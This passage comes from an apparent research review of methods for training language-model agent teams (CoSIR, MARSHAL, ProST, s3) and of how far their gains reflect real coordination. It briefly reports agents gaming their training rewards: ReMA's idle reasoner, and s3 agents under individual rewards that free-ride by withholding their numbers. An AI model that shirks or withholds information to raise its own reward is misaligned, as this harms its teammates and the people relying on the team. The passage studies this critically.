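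The increase in premature termination is harder to explain. Teams can't end the five-round discussions on HiddenBench and SplitQA early, so the judge may have applied the label to agents that settled on an answer before all the facts had been shared. On MathChat, the model may have finished too soon. The published rates combine the three tasks, so they don't show where the increase occurred. The bias towards short conversations in ReMA is an unlikely cause, because CoSIR's training code divides each response's contribution by a fixed constant, not by the number of turns.

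### More sharing but as much withholding

Information withholding barely changed, from 18.5% before training to 18.7% after, which is surprising for a method that rewards sharing. Chen and colleagues also measured several behaviours directly, and each changed as intended in all three models.

| Task | Behaviour (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Private facts that their holders disclosed | 68.5 → 74.3 | 24.5 → 33.9 | 9.9 → 15.3 |
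| HiddenBench | Messages responding to teammates | 59.4 → 65.8 | 64.0 → 73.4 | 93.1 → 95.4 |
| Silo-Bench | Agents listing all their own data | 55.3 → 65.4 | 74.8 → 78.4 | 76.8 → 85.9 |
| Silo-Bench | Messages giving a result without the speaker's data | 16.2 → 12.8 | 10.2 → 8.1 | 10.6 → 9.3 |
| SplitQA | Agents with a relevant paragraph who stated its key fact | 52.9 → 58.2 | 56.8 → 62.9 | 33.6 → 35.7 |
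| MathChat | Messages that try to correct an error | 2.5 → 11.1 | 4.9 → 6.2 | 40.1 → 44.4 |

The disclosure rates suggest that the judge missed much of the withholding. Before training, Gemma agents disclosed 9.9% of their private facts on HiddenBench. At most about one conversation in ten could have included every fact, so at least one agent withheld a fact in roughly nine out of ten. By the same reasoning, at least three quarters of Qwen3-4B's conversations left out at least one fact. A pooled withholding rate of 18.5% is hard to reconcile with these figures, even allowing for the other tasks.

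The judge may count withholding only when an agent clearly should have spoken up. Chen and colleagues say that the disclosure measures and the MAST label capture different aspects of information sharing. The program counts a fact as disclosed when at least 60% of its content words appear in the holder's message. This can miss paraphrases, so part of the increase in disclosure could come from agents repeating their briefings more literally.

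Agents can respond to one another without sharing much information. Before training, 93.1% of Gemma's messages responded to a teammate, even though its agents disclosed few of their private facts.

One HiddenBench problem illustrates how disclosure can change a decision. Four agents must choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm, and the shared facts favour Central Depot because it is near a highway and has modern loading facilities. Each agent also has one private fact:

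- Bayview Warehouse has lost half its roof.
- Flooding threatens Central Depot's foundation.
- Lightning has destroyed Central Depot's backup generator.
- Hilltop Storage is the only site with a full staff.

The right choice is Hilltop Storage. In the untrained Qwen3-8B team, Agent 3 mentions the risk of choosing "a warehouse with a damaged generator" but never says that Central Depot has one. Agent 4 doesn't mention Hilltop's staff. All four agents choose Bayview, which is missing half its roof. In the trained team, Agents 3 and 4 both state their facts in the first round. Agent 1, which first recommended Central Depot, discusses the generator failure in the second round, and all four agents eventually choose Hilltop.

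### Comparison with two workflows and an outcome reward

Chen and colleagues compared CoSIR with two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. In the Theory-of-Mind workflow (ToM), an agent writes a private description of what it and its teammates believe, then writes its public message. In TalkHier, an agent drafts a message and revises it after feedback from a reviewer. Both methods use the same number of agents and public turns as CoSIR but call the model two or three times per turn.

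The third comparison, Outcome-RL, trains the model through self-play in the same rating game but rewards only the team's final result. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Task (%) | Untrained | ToM | TalkHier | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | 64.23 | 68.85 | 65.38 | 67.31 | 75.00 |
| Silo-Bench | 63.53 | 71.70 | 68.63 | 68.25 | 68.93 |
| SplitQA | 57.50 | 56.43 | 53.93 | 57.50 | 60.00 |
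| MathChat | 78.48 | 73.95 | 81.96 | 79.55 | 82.45 |
| BenchForm | 49.80 | 51.05 | 56.80 | 51.80 | 53.05 |
| Einstein Puzzles | 3.58 | 5.42 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.25 |
| Collaboration Tax | 35.48 | 26.78 | 35.45 | 34.98 | 38.78 |

CoSIR improved on the untrained model in all seven tasks, as did its versions for the two smaller models, although some gains were small, such as 0.36 points for Qwen3-4B on SplitQA. The average gain per task was about 4.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.0 for Gemma. Qwen3-8B's largest gain, nearly 11 points, came on HiddenBench, which closely resembles the training games in which shared ratings favour a wrong option.

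The two workflows, ToM and TalkHier, sometimes did better than CoSIR. ToM had the highest Silo-Bench score with Qwen3-8B, and TalkHier had the highest BenchForm score with all three models. But their results depended heavily on the model. Compared with the untrained team, TalkHier raised the sum of the seven scores by 12.06 points for Qwen3-8B but lowered it by 11.42 for Qwen3-4B and 4.50 for Gemma. ToM raised the sum by 1.57 points for the largest model but lowered it by 13.95 and 19.55 for the other two.

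Outcome-RL raised the sum by 11.12 points for Qwen3-8B but only 1.74 for Qwen3-4B and 3.06 for Gemma, while CoSIR raised it by 24.70 to 31.85. Chen and colleagues take this as support for rewarding individual messages. But part of CoSIR's advantage may come from the amount of feedback, because it scores every candidate message at every turn, while Outcome-RL assigns the final result to the conversation the agents actually had. With about 180 games per run, Outcome-RL provides little feedback, so longer training might narrow the gap.

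Chen and colleagues report failure rates only for the untrained models and CoSIR, so their results don't show how an ordinary outcome reward affects these failures. Outcome-RL might also have reduced ignored input, or it might have produced idle agents like ReMA's reasoner. The increase in stopping problems could come from CoSIR's rewards or from training on the rating game in general. Failure rates for Outcome-RL, which uses the same game, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

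### Better teammates or better calculators

Sceptics could argue that CoSIR made each agent more capable and that the lower failure rates followed from that. The scores on three general tests count against this. They cover school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval):

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.9 → 93.7 | 77.6 → 77.8 | 84.4 → 84.1 |
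| Qwen3-4B | 93.3 → 93.1 | 75.3 → 74.7 | 81.5 → 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.9 → 89.7 | 63.5 → 63.8 | 75.1 → 75.0 |

No score changed by more than 0.8 points, so a broad increase in ability is unlikely. But the training was meant to keep these scores steady. It taught the model to imitate its own original answers to general prompts, and it penalised drift from the original model. The tests also don't measure the individual skills that the rating game teaches, such as tracking scattered facts, updating a running total and choosing the option that the evidence favours.

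Those skills could raise a team's score without better communication. On Silo-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that agents often gathered enough information but failed to combine it correctly. On the easiest tasks, the strongest model they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 88.0% for partial correctness but had a success rate of only 62.0%. CoSIR's reward for correct totals could directly help agents combine information.

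The gains on MathChat and BenchForm also need an explanation that doesn't depend on a team, because each benchmark involves only one language model. These gains make up 23% of CoSIR's total gain for Qwen3-8B, 12% for Qwen3-4B and 17% for Gemma. On MathChat, the trained model may have become better at using feedback from the user proxy. Using feedback resembles listening to a teammate, but a coding agent working alone also needs this skill to respond to error messages.

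The failure rates are consistent with both explanations. Of the four failures that became less common, only ignored input always requires a partner, and it accounts for about a fifth of the total fall. The pooled rates include the MathChat conversations, so some of the fall in any of these failures could come from conversations without a second model.

A word-counting problem from Silo-Bench offers some evidence that the agents learned to cooperate. Four agents, each holding four words, must count how often "delta" appears across all 16. The correct total is five. In the untrained team, Agent 2 reports two occurrences when it has only one, the agents repeat their counts without showing their words, and all four arrive at 18. The trained team still miscounts at first, with Agent 3 reporting no occurrences when it has two. But in the second round Agent 3 lists its words, so Agent 1 can recount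 them and correct the total.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on HiddenBench and found that a model's accuracy when given all the facts did not reliably predict how well a team of its copies performed. Discussion raised accuracy by 45 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro but not at all for GPT-5-nano. Stronger individual reasoning alone is therefore less likely to explain CoSIR's gains on this benchmark, especially since disclosure also rose.

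A solo test of the trained models would provide much better evidence. Three of the benchmarks already include one, in which a single agent receives all the information, but Chen and colleagues report only the team scores. Sun and colleagues define the collaboration tax as the difference between the two:

$$\text{tax} = s_{solo} - s_{team}$$

CoSIR raised the team score of Qwen3-8B on their tasks from 35.48 to 38.78. If training also raised its solo score by 3.3 points, the tax would be unchanged, and the improvement would not be evidence of better coordination. If the solo score stayed the same, the tax would fall by 3.3 points. Even that drop might not be entirely due to cooperation, because across the 11 models that Sun and colleagues tested, more capable models lost a smaller share of their solo score when they worked in pairs.

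## Failure rates after self-play in games and after supervised fine-tuning

The CoSIR study lacks single-agent scores for its trained models. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a trained model both alone and in teams, and used MAST to compare failures before and after training. The model learned by playing small games with copies of itself and never practised in the teams used for testing, so any improvement in teamwork had to carry over from the games.

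After this training, a judge model found fewer failures between agents. The trained model also scored higher than before on a set of science questions when working in teams, although it scored lower when working alone. A real gain in coordination would produce this pattern, but the differences amount to a few questions, and the solo and team tests used different software.

### Learning from three games

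Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, one of the models in the CoSIR experiments, on three games. They trained a specialist on each game and a generalist on all three. Two copies of the model compete in Tic-Tac-Toe and three-card Kuhn Poker, and cooperate in Mini Hanabi. In Mini Hanabi, each player sees the other's cards but not its own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint. The players share a point for every card they play in the right order, up to four points, and lose all their points after three mistakes.

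The training method changes GRPO in two ways. It gives each turn its own advantage, and it compares a player only with others in the same role. For role p and turn k of a game with K turns, the advantage is

$$A_k^{p} = \sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j^{p} - \text{mean}(R^{p})$$

As in MAGRPO, the sum covers the rewards from turn k onwards, so a useful hint gets credit for the points that follow it, and a later blunder gets none for points the team had already scored. The second term is the average of these sums for the same role. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the first player has an advantage. If first players average +0.4 and second players −0.4, a draw worth 0 counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second.

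The method still divides each player's contribution to an update by that player's number of turns, and Zhang and colleagues blame this division for ReMA's idle reasoner. But a player can't gain by sending blank messages in these games, because an invalid move loses the player 10 points and ends the game.

Yuan and colleagues then put the models into two existing kinds of team without further training. In Multi-Agent Debate (MAD), agents argue for opposing answers and try to convince a third agent. In AutoGen, one agent proposes a solution and another responds in place of a human user.

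### What an 11.5% reduction could mean

The failure analysis covers debates in MAD on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The judge model was DeepSeek R1, according to slides that Yuan and colleagues presented in 2026. They report that training reduced inter-agent misalignment by 11.5% and system design issues by about 7%. They attribute the drop in misalignment mainly to reductions in task derailment and ignored input. The text of the paper gives no figure for task verification or for any single failure mode.

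It also doesn't say whether the reductions are percentage points or relative changes. In the CoSIR experiments, inter-agent misalignment fell by 5.8 points, or 8.6% of its starting rate. The 11.5% reduction after game training is about twice as large if it is in points, but only about a third larger if it is relative. The two studies also used different tasks and judges.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of all debates, of failed debates or of all the failures the judge found. If they are shares of all the failures found, the three categories must add up to 100%, so falls of 11.5 and 7 points in two of them would mean that task verification's share rose by 18.5 points. If the judge labelled one debate per question, 22 fewer debates with misalignment would be a fall of 11.1 points, and 23 fewer would be a fall of 11.6. Neither matches 11.5, so the figure may be a relative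 change, or the judge may have labelled a different number of debates.

Better answers may also explain some of the reduction. After training, 15 more of the 198 debates ended with the correct answer, and a judge may find more faults in a debate that ends with a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues single out two failure modes, ignored input and derailment, and only ignored input requires a partner. Without separate figures for each, it remains possible that derailment accounts for most of the reduction.

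### The same model alone and in a team

The table gives the scores of the untrained model and the generalist in each setting.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Alone | MAD | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 87.60 → 89.90 | 90.20 → 92.80 | 93.40 → 95.20 |
| GSM8K | 94.60 → 94.60 | 95.91 → 95.60 | 94.69 → 94.54 |
| AQUA | 39.80 → 52.00 | 80.71 → 83.86 | 85.04 → 86.61 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.70 → 33.30 | 40.00 → 46.67 | 56.67 → 66.67 |
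| AMC 2023 | 70.00 → 75.00 | 75.00 → 80.00 | 87.50 → 92.50 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 57.10 → 59.90 | 87.42 → 87.36 | 89.21 → 89.53 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.39 → 34.85 | 37.88 → 45.45 | 47.47 → 50.00 |
| Average | 60.74 → 62.79 | 72.45 → 75.96 | 79.14 → 82.15 |

The average rises by 2.05 points when the model works alone, 3.51 points in MAD and 3.01 points in AutoGen. If the solo gain carried over fully to the teams, better individual ability would account for 58% of the improvement in MAD and 68% in AutoGen.

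The individual benchmarks don't fit that simple account. Most of the solo gain comes from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The untrained model scores 39.80% on AQUA when working alone and 80.71% in MAD, a suspiciously large difference. Yuan and colleagues scored single agents and teams with different programs, so the untrained model may have lost points when working alone because of how it formatted its answers. Part of the solo gain could then come from better formatting.

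On AMC 2023 the generalist gains exactly 5 points in all three settings, and on MATH500 it gains about 2 in each. Improved individual ability could explain both results. But on AIME and GPQA, the generalist scores lower than the untrained model when alone and higher in both teams. These two benchmarks account for almost 60% of each team's total gain, and improved individual ability, at least as the solo tests measure it, can't explain that share.

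On GPQA's 198 questions, the number of correct answers fell from 78 to 69 solo, but rose from 75 to 90 in MAD and from 94 to 99 in AutoGen. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The solo loss of 4.5 points is less than one standard error and the MAD gain of 7.6 points is about one and a half, so either could be due to chance. On AIME's 30 problems, the generalist solved one fewer alone, two more in MAD and three more in AutoGen.

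The opposite changes on GPQA also depend on comparing tests run in different software. The same pattern would appear if the software misparsed some of the generalist's solo answers. Running the single agent in the teams' software, with the same prompts where possible, would remove this explanation.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-8B. Its average score rose by 2.60 points in MAD and 3.90 in AutoGen, so the team gains were not limited to the smaller model. But its GPQA score in MAD, the setting of the failure analysis, rose only from 53.03% to 53.54%, a difference of one question. The results for this model include no single-agent scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model getting better at answering alone.

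### Whether cooperative games teach cooperation

If the games teach teamwork, a model trained in a cooperative game should do better in a cooperative team. The next table includes a model trained with the method from *SPIRAL* (2025), which uses self-play only in competitive games. The scores are averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Alone | MAD | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
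| *SPIRAL* | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker | Not reported | 75.24 | 80.34 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

The model trained with the *SPIRAL* method scores highest alone but lowest of any trained model in both teams. Solo ability predicts poorly how these models rank in a team, which is evidence against the claim that the gains are only individual.

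Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate, while cooperative games are necessary for good results in AutoGen. Their main evidence is that adding Mini Hanabi to the two competitive games raises the AutoGen score by 1.81 points, from 80.34 to 82.15, but the debate (MAD) score by only 0.72. However, more than half of the AutoGen gain comes from two AIME problems. The Kuhn Poker specialist, which trained only on a competitive game, scored the same in AutoGen as the Mini Hanabi specialist. It also beat the model trained on both competitive games by 1.2 points, so differences of about a point may be noise.

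The Tic-Tac-Toe specialist's result is another reason to doubt that a good Hanabi score requires cooperative training. It had never worked with a teammate, yet it scored 50% of the maximum in Mini Hanabi, compared with 30% for the untrained model and 56% for the Hanabi specialist. Part of this improvement came from keeping its replies short. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Tic-Tac-Toe specialist without a penalty for long replies, it lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games by writing too much, compared with 9.6% for the specialist trained with the penalty, and it scored 38% rather than 50%.

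Shorter replies could also reduce the number of failure labels in MAD. The tests cut off any output after 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a judge might read an unfinished reply as ignoring the other debater or drifting off the question. The solo tests had the same limit, so this explanation works only if long replies caused more trouble in debates. Counting unfinished replies in both settings would show whether they did.

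Some of the model's written reasoning concerns its partner. In one AutoGen conversation, the assistant answered 17.5 m/s but left out the word that ends the conversation. The Hanabi specialist's reasoning raised the possibility that the assistant was unsure of its answer. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a skill carried over from Hanabi, where a player must work out why a teammate gave a hint. An agent that detects such omissions might prevent some premature endings. But the assistant may have left the word out by mistake, and one example doesn't show how often the untrained model reasons this way.

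### Teaching a team from divided-up solo work

*ProST* (2025), by researchers at Stony Brook University and Oracle, tests a team trained only by supervised fine-tuning. If that training also reduces coordination failures, reinforcement learning is not necessary to reduce them.

The team works in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including email, shopping and payments. An orchestrator divides a request into subtasks. An executor writes code to carry out each one, and a critic gives feedback when the executor can't fix an error. To text some friends, for instance, the team has to log in, retrieve the contact list, choose the recipients and send the message.

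The fine-tuning examples were adapted from a single model's work rather than recorded from real teamwork. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B first solved the training tasks alone, sometimes with hints. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then divided 2,708 of the successful runs into messages between the three agents. It could assign the existing steps to subtasks and add the surrounding plans and reports, but it could not change the code. The agents therefore learn what a teammate's message should look like by imitating these examples, not from the results of working together.

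In standard fine-tuning, the model trains on every subtask of an example from the start. ProST begins with a few and adds more in later passes through the data. For the orchestrator, the quantity to maximise in pass e is

$$J^{(e)} = \sum_{i \in S^{(e)}} \log \pi(s_i \mid I, h_i)$$

where S⁽ᵉ⁾ is the set of subtasks included in that pass, and π is the probability that the model writes the example's subtask s_i, given its instructions I and the history h_i. A subtask with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11, so training pushes the model towards the example. With six subtasks, the first pass covers only the second and third. The last of the five passes covers all six, including the login, which the researchers consider less important.

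The main test has 168 tasks. These are the percentages each system completed:

| Model | Prompted team | Fine-tuned single agent | Fine-tuned team | ProST team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.9 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 20.2 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 32.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 30.9 | 32.1 | 34.5 | 46.4 |

ProST teams had completion rates 15.5 to 26.8 points higher than prompted teams, so a team can improve a great deal without reinforcement learning. But with standard fine-tuning, the team completed at most four more tasks than a single agent, and with Llama it completed two fewer. An agent working alone can therefore get most of the benefit of standard fine-tuning.

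ProST teams did clearly better than the fine-tuned single agents, but the researchers didn't train a single agent with ProST. The method is meant to help small models learn long tasks, which single agents also struggle with, so the additional gain could come from more capable members rather than better coordination.

Changing the set of subtasks gradually matters more than the order of the subtasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, ProST completed 42.3% of tasks, and a version that started with all the subtasks and removed them over time completed 39.9%. Training on all the subtasks throughout gave 35.7%, and choosing subtasks at random gave 34.5%.

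The advantage also shrinks on a harder set of 417 tasks involving apps absent from the training examples. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen team completed 13.7% of them after standard fine-tuning and 14.1% after ProST, while the fine-tuned single agent completed 16.8%. With the other three models, the ProST team remained ahead of the single agent by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

### Fewer failures than another trained team

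The ProST paper reports that its teams made fewer errors than teams given standard fine-tuning in every MAST category and subcategory, with the largest improvement in failures between agents. The text gives no rates, so the size of the reductions is unclear. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, which had also produced the solo runs behind the training examples, so it might favour a team that imitates those runs more closely.

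This comparison of two teams with supervised training shows that a better order of training can reduce the failures a judge finds. It doesn't include the prompted team or a team trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much supervised training reduces failures compared with prompting alone, or whether reinforcement learning would reduce them more.

A separate count covers error messages from AppWorld. For subtask i, the error rate is

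$$E_i = \frac{\text{successful tasks with an error at subtask } i}{\text{successful tasks that reached subtask } i} \times 100\%$$

The rate at each position is the share of successful tasks reaching that subtask that produced at least one error there, so 10 such tasks out of 40 would give a rate of 25%. ProST had lower rates at most positions. This measure does not depend on the judge's opinion, but it leaves out failed tasks, where the worst errors probably occurred. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen teams completed 60 tasks after standard fine-tuning and 71 after ProST, and fewer of those reached the later subtasks.

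These error messages mainly reflect the executor's coding, though a poor plan can also cause them. The orchestrator's ability seems to matter a good deal. A ProST team with a 14-billion-parameter orchestrator and two 7-billion-parameter assistants completed 36.9% of tasks, while the reverse arrangement completed 32.7% despite having more parameters in total. The researchers suggest that weak planning causes more trial and error by the executor. If so, a stronger planner could reduce failures that appear in its teammates' work.

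The table below gives both studies' results for each MAST category and for the two failure modes that Yuan and colleagues name. Neither study states what its percentages count.

| MAST category or failure mode | MARSHAL, compared with the untrained model | ProST, compared with standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Down about 7% | Down, amount not reported in the text |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Down 11.5% | Down the most, amount not reported in the text |
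| 2.3 Task derailment | A main source of the fall, amount not reported in the text | Down, amount not reported in the text |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | A main source of the fall, amount not reported in the text | Down, amount not reported in the text |
| Task verification | Not reported in the text | Down, amount not reported in the text |

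## Tests that hold individual ability and budget equal

Neither the MARSHAL study nor the ProST study had a fully matched single-agent comparison, and illusory coordination shows that a high score alone does not prove teamwork. A better test compares the trained team with agents that had the same practice and computing budget but lacked one component of teamwork.

### Four controls and what they rule out

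| Control | What changes | Ruled out if the trained team still does better | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-trained agents with equal training | Agents train alone on the same problems, with as many attempts | More practice on the task | The team benefits from more tries at test time |
| Best-of-N with equal tokens | N solo-trained agents work independently, and any success counts | More agents, more tries and more computation | The team's members are individually stronger |
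| Messaging switched off | The team keeps its shared reward but cannot communicate | More tries, and anything a shared reward teaches without messages | The silent team is worse than ordinary independent agents |
| Individual reward | Agents train together and can talk, but each earns only for its own success | Practice with teammates and the ability to talk | Another form of reward would work as well |

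Solo training and best-of-N work best as a combined baseline, because a developer could have trained four agents alone and run them independently instead of training a team of four. However, best-of-N can overstate the independent agents' performance. It is fair in a maze, where reaching the exit is unmistakable, but someone who asks four agents an open question may not know which answer is right.

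Tests need to match budgets because teams usually use more compute than single agents. According to *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic makes two or three model calls for each step where a single agent makes one.

Matching token use is difficult when a company runs the model and reports the counts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) found the reported counts unreliable, so it compared systems by the allowance requested. A single agent and a sequential team, both running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, had the same nominal allowance of 100 thinking tokens. The team scored 46.2% and the single agent 33.3%, but the team also wrote 527 visible words to the single agent's 138. With an allowance of 1,000 tokens, the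 single agent scored 55.1% and the team 50.7%.

Experimenters can also limit messages without removing them. In *TeamGym* (2026), a test of decisions based on scattered information, raising the message limit for GPT-5.5 agents from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. A limit of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

Few studies of trained teams include all of these controls. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward, with a "CEO" agent that hires specialists. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, note that its developers did not train a single agent on the same tasks, and that a single agent given the same number of tokens recovered about three fifths of the team's gain. They designed their own experiments around these missing comparisons. (This group, led by Kunal Jha, is not the one that studied lone agents on ITBench.)

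### Pooling private numbers

In *s3*, all agents on a team run on the same weights and have no assigned roles or turn order. Each agent works at its own pace on its own copy of the task and decides when to send messages and read its inbox. Agents get new random names in every episode, so they can't learn habits tied to a particular teammate.

The whole team receives one reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\left(1, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\tau_i|}{NL}\right)\right)$$

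S is 1 if at least one agent gives the right final answer and 0 otherwise. |τ_i| is the number of tokens agent i writes, and each of the N agents may write up to L tokens. A team that succeeds after using half its total allowance gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. As in GRPO, the training code compares eight attempts at each problem, and it assigns a team's advantage to every token its members write.

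In the number-pooling task, each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 99, written in English. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Sorting four numbers is easy, so the challenge is to send one's own number, read the others and wait until everyone has reported.

Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on this task. Its teams succeeded 1.6% of the time before training and 93.2% after training with a shared reward. Teams that learned by imitating successful teams reached 34.9%, and teams trained with individual rewards reached 12.5%. All three training methods used the same number of practice conversations, so the amount of practice in exchanging messages does not explain the difference.

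The imitation control started slowly because only about seven of the 256 teams in each early update succeeded, and it learned nothing from the rest. The task also has no best-of-N control, since an agent without messages has no access to the other numbers.

A program sorted the failed teams by cause, so these figures don't depend on a judge model. The last three columns cover the second half of training.

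| Cause (% of failed teams) | Start of training | Shared reward | Imitation | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent never sent a message | 53 | 13 | 38 | 74 |
| An agent only asked for the others' numbers | 17 | 1.5 | 15 | 9 |
| An agent misstated its number | 8 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| An agent left a message unread | 10 | 0.3 | 8 | 1.4 |
| An agent had all the numbers but gave a wrong one | 6 | 71 | 22 | 6 |
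| An agent had all the numbers but dropped, repeated or misordered them | 3 | 12 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

In MAST's terms, an agent that never sends its number is withholding information, and one that leaves a message unread is ignoring input. At the start of training, about 97% of teams failed, and in about 76% of all teams the cause was a number that an agent had not sent or had misstated. In the second half of training with a shared reward, only about 11% of teams failed, and this cause accounted for failures in about 2% of all teams. Failures from unread messages fell from about 10% of teams to almost none. About 8% of teams still failed because an agent that had received every number gave a wrong one, an error that an agent working alone could also make.

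This is the clearest case so far of joint training removing failures between agents while individual errors remain. However, the prompt tells the agents to share their numbers and includes an example message. The model may have partly learned to follow these instructions, which a larger model might do without training.

### Why larger teams need more reliable messages

To complete the list, an agent needs N − 1 transfers, one from each teammate. A transfer includes sending, reading and correctly recording a number. If each transfer succeeds independently with probability q, the agent gets all of them with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N agents can submit the list, so the team's chance of success has the upper bound

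$$P \leq \min\left(1,\; N q^{N-1}\right)$$

With q = 0.9, a given agent collects every number 72.9% of the time in a team of four, but only 20.6% of the time in a team of 16. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of agents gives bounds of 2.9 and 3.3. Both exceed 1, so neither limits the team's success rate. At this q, the bound takes effect only with 35 or more agents. With q = 0.5, success is at most 50% with four agents and 0.05% with 16.

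Success can fall well before the bound requires it to. Suppose the only failures are agents that don't send their numbers. The team can then succeed only if at most one agent is silent. A single silent agent can still complete the list, because it knows its own number and receives the others, but if two are silent, no agent has every number. If each agent sends with probability 0.9, the team can succeed 95% of the time with four agents and 51% of the time with 16.

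Jha and colleagues trained policies in teams of four agents, then tested them in larger teams. With eight agents, shared-reward teams still succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with about 2% for imitation. With 12 agents, shared-reward teams led both controls by 18 points, and with 16 agents every method did badly.

### One broadcast each, or silence

Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and most of the other teams exchanged direct messages. Teams with a shared reward then began broadcasting to everyone, repeatedly at first. By the end, about 80% of teams used exactly one broadcast per agent.

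This habit spread because training compared attempts at the same problem. In the first half of training, teams with one broadcast each had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than teams that used direct messages on the same problem, so their messages tended to have higher advantages.

The shared reward could also have encouraged laziness. It is larger for successful teams that use fewer tokens, and the training code divides each team's update by the number of tokens the team wrote, much as ReMA divided by the number of turns. But a team cannot succeed at this task once two of its agents are silent, so silence was seldom rewarded.

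Under individual rewards, the agents learned to wait before sending messages. The share that read their inbox before sending anything rose from 20% to 48%, while under a shared reward it fell to 0.4%. Late in training, agents that never sent their number were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those that did, although a silent agent lowered its team's chance of success by about 6 percentage points. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if all contribute but each player does better by letting the others contribute.

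Agents that never sent a message don't seem to have stayed silent as a deliberate strategy. They planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. For many, a notification interrupted their first turn. They read the incoming message, turned their attention to the inbox and never sent their own number.

### Searching a maze

In the second task, one agent could succeed alone, so the experiment could include a best-of-N control. The agents explore a branching maze with three doors at each junction and 27 dead-end rooms, one of which is the exit. Each agent moves through its own copy of the maze, and the team succeeds when any agent reaches the exit. A complete search can take 780 moves, which usually exceeds a single agent's budget. Agents can save effort by announcing which branch they are taking and reporting the branches they have finished.

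The model was Qwen3-1.7B. Before reinforcement learning, it learned from scripted demonstrations in smaller mazes, in which four explorers announced and reported their branches. The solo learner's demonstrations used the same mazes without messages. Reinforcement learning then gave both learners 512 individual attempts per update, either as 128 teams of four or as 512 lone agents, with the same token allowance per agent. These are the success rates for four agents:

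| Training | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and shared reward | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Messages and individual reward | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| Shared reward without messages | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Solo training, best-of-four | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| Messages and shared reward, no demonstrations | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Solo training, best-of-four, no demonstrations | 12.0 | 15.1 |

Removing messages lowered the team's score by 19 points, but this figure overstates the value of teamwork. The silent team scored 10 points lower than the solo-trained agents, which couldn't communicate either. The silent team's training had started from the team demonstrations, where agents use messages to spread out, and without messages its agents too often took the first door on the list. The solo-trained agents split almost evenly among the three doors by chance. The communicating team's 9.4-point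 lead over best-of-four is therefore the fairer estimate of the coordination gain.

That lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence because making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. The lead is about three times its standard error, which with six test runs gives a p-value of about 0.03. Correcting for two comparisons doubles this to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

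The lead also depends on the size of the team:

| Number of agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over best-of-N (points) | −8.3 | +4.7 | +9.4 | +7.3 | +0.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

With six agents, the lead was about seven points and was still significant after the same correction. But the correction does not account for testing seven team sizes, and the lead would not be significant if it did.

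The lead disappears in larger teams because independent search leaves little room for improvement. If each agent has a probability p of finding the exit, at least one of N independent agents finds it with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With p = 1/3, this gives 80% for four agents, 96% for eight and 99.8% for 16. At that point, coordination can only reduce the number of agents needed. In the experiment, four communicating agents did almost as well as six solo-trained ones.

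The best evidence against the sceptics' explanation comes from testing agents alone. A member of the trained team solved 8.3 points fewer mazes on its own than a solo-trained agent did. The team's lead therefore did not come from better individual searchers, although an agent trained with teammates may have been at a disadvantage without them.

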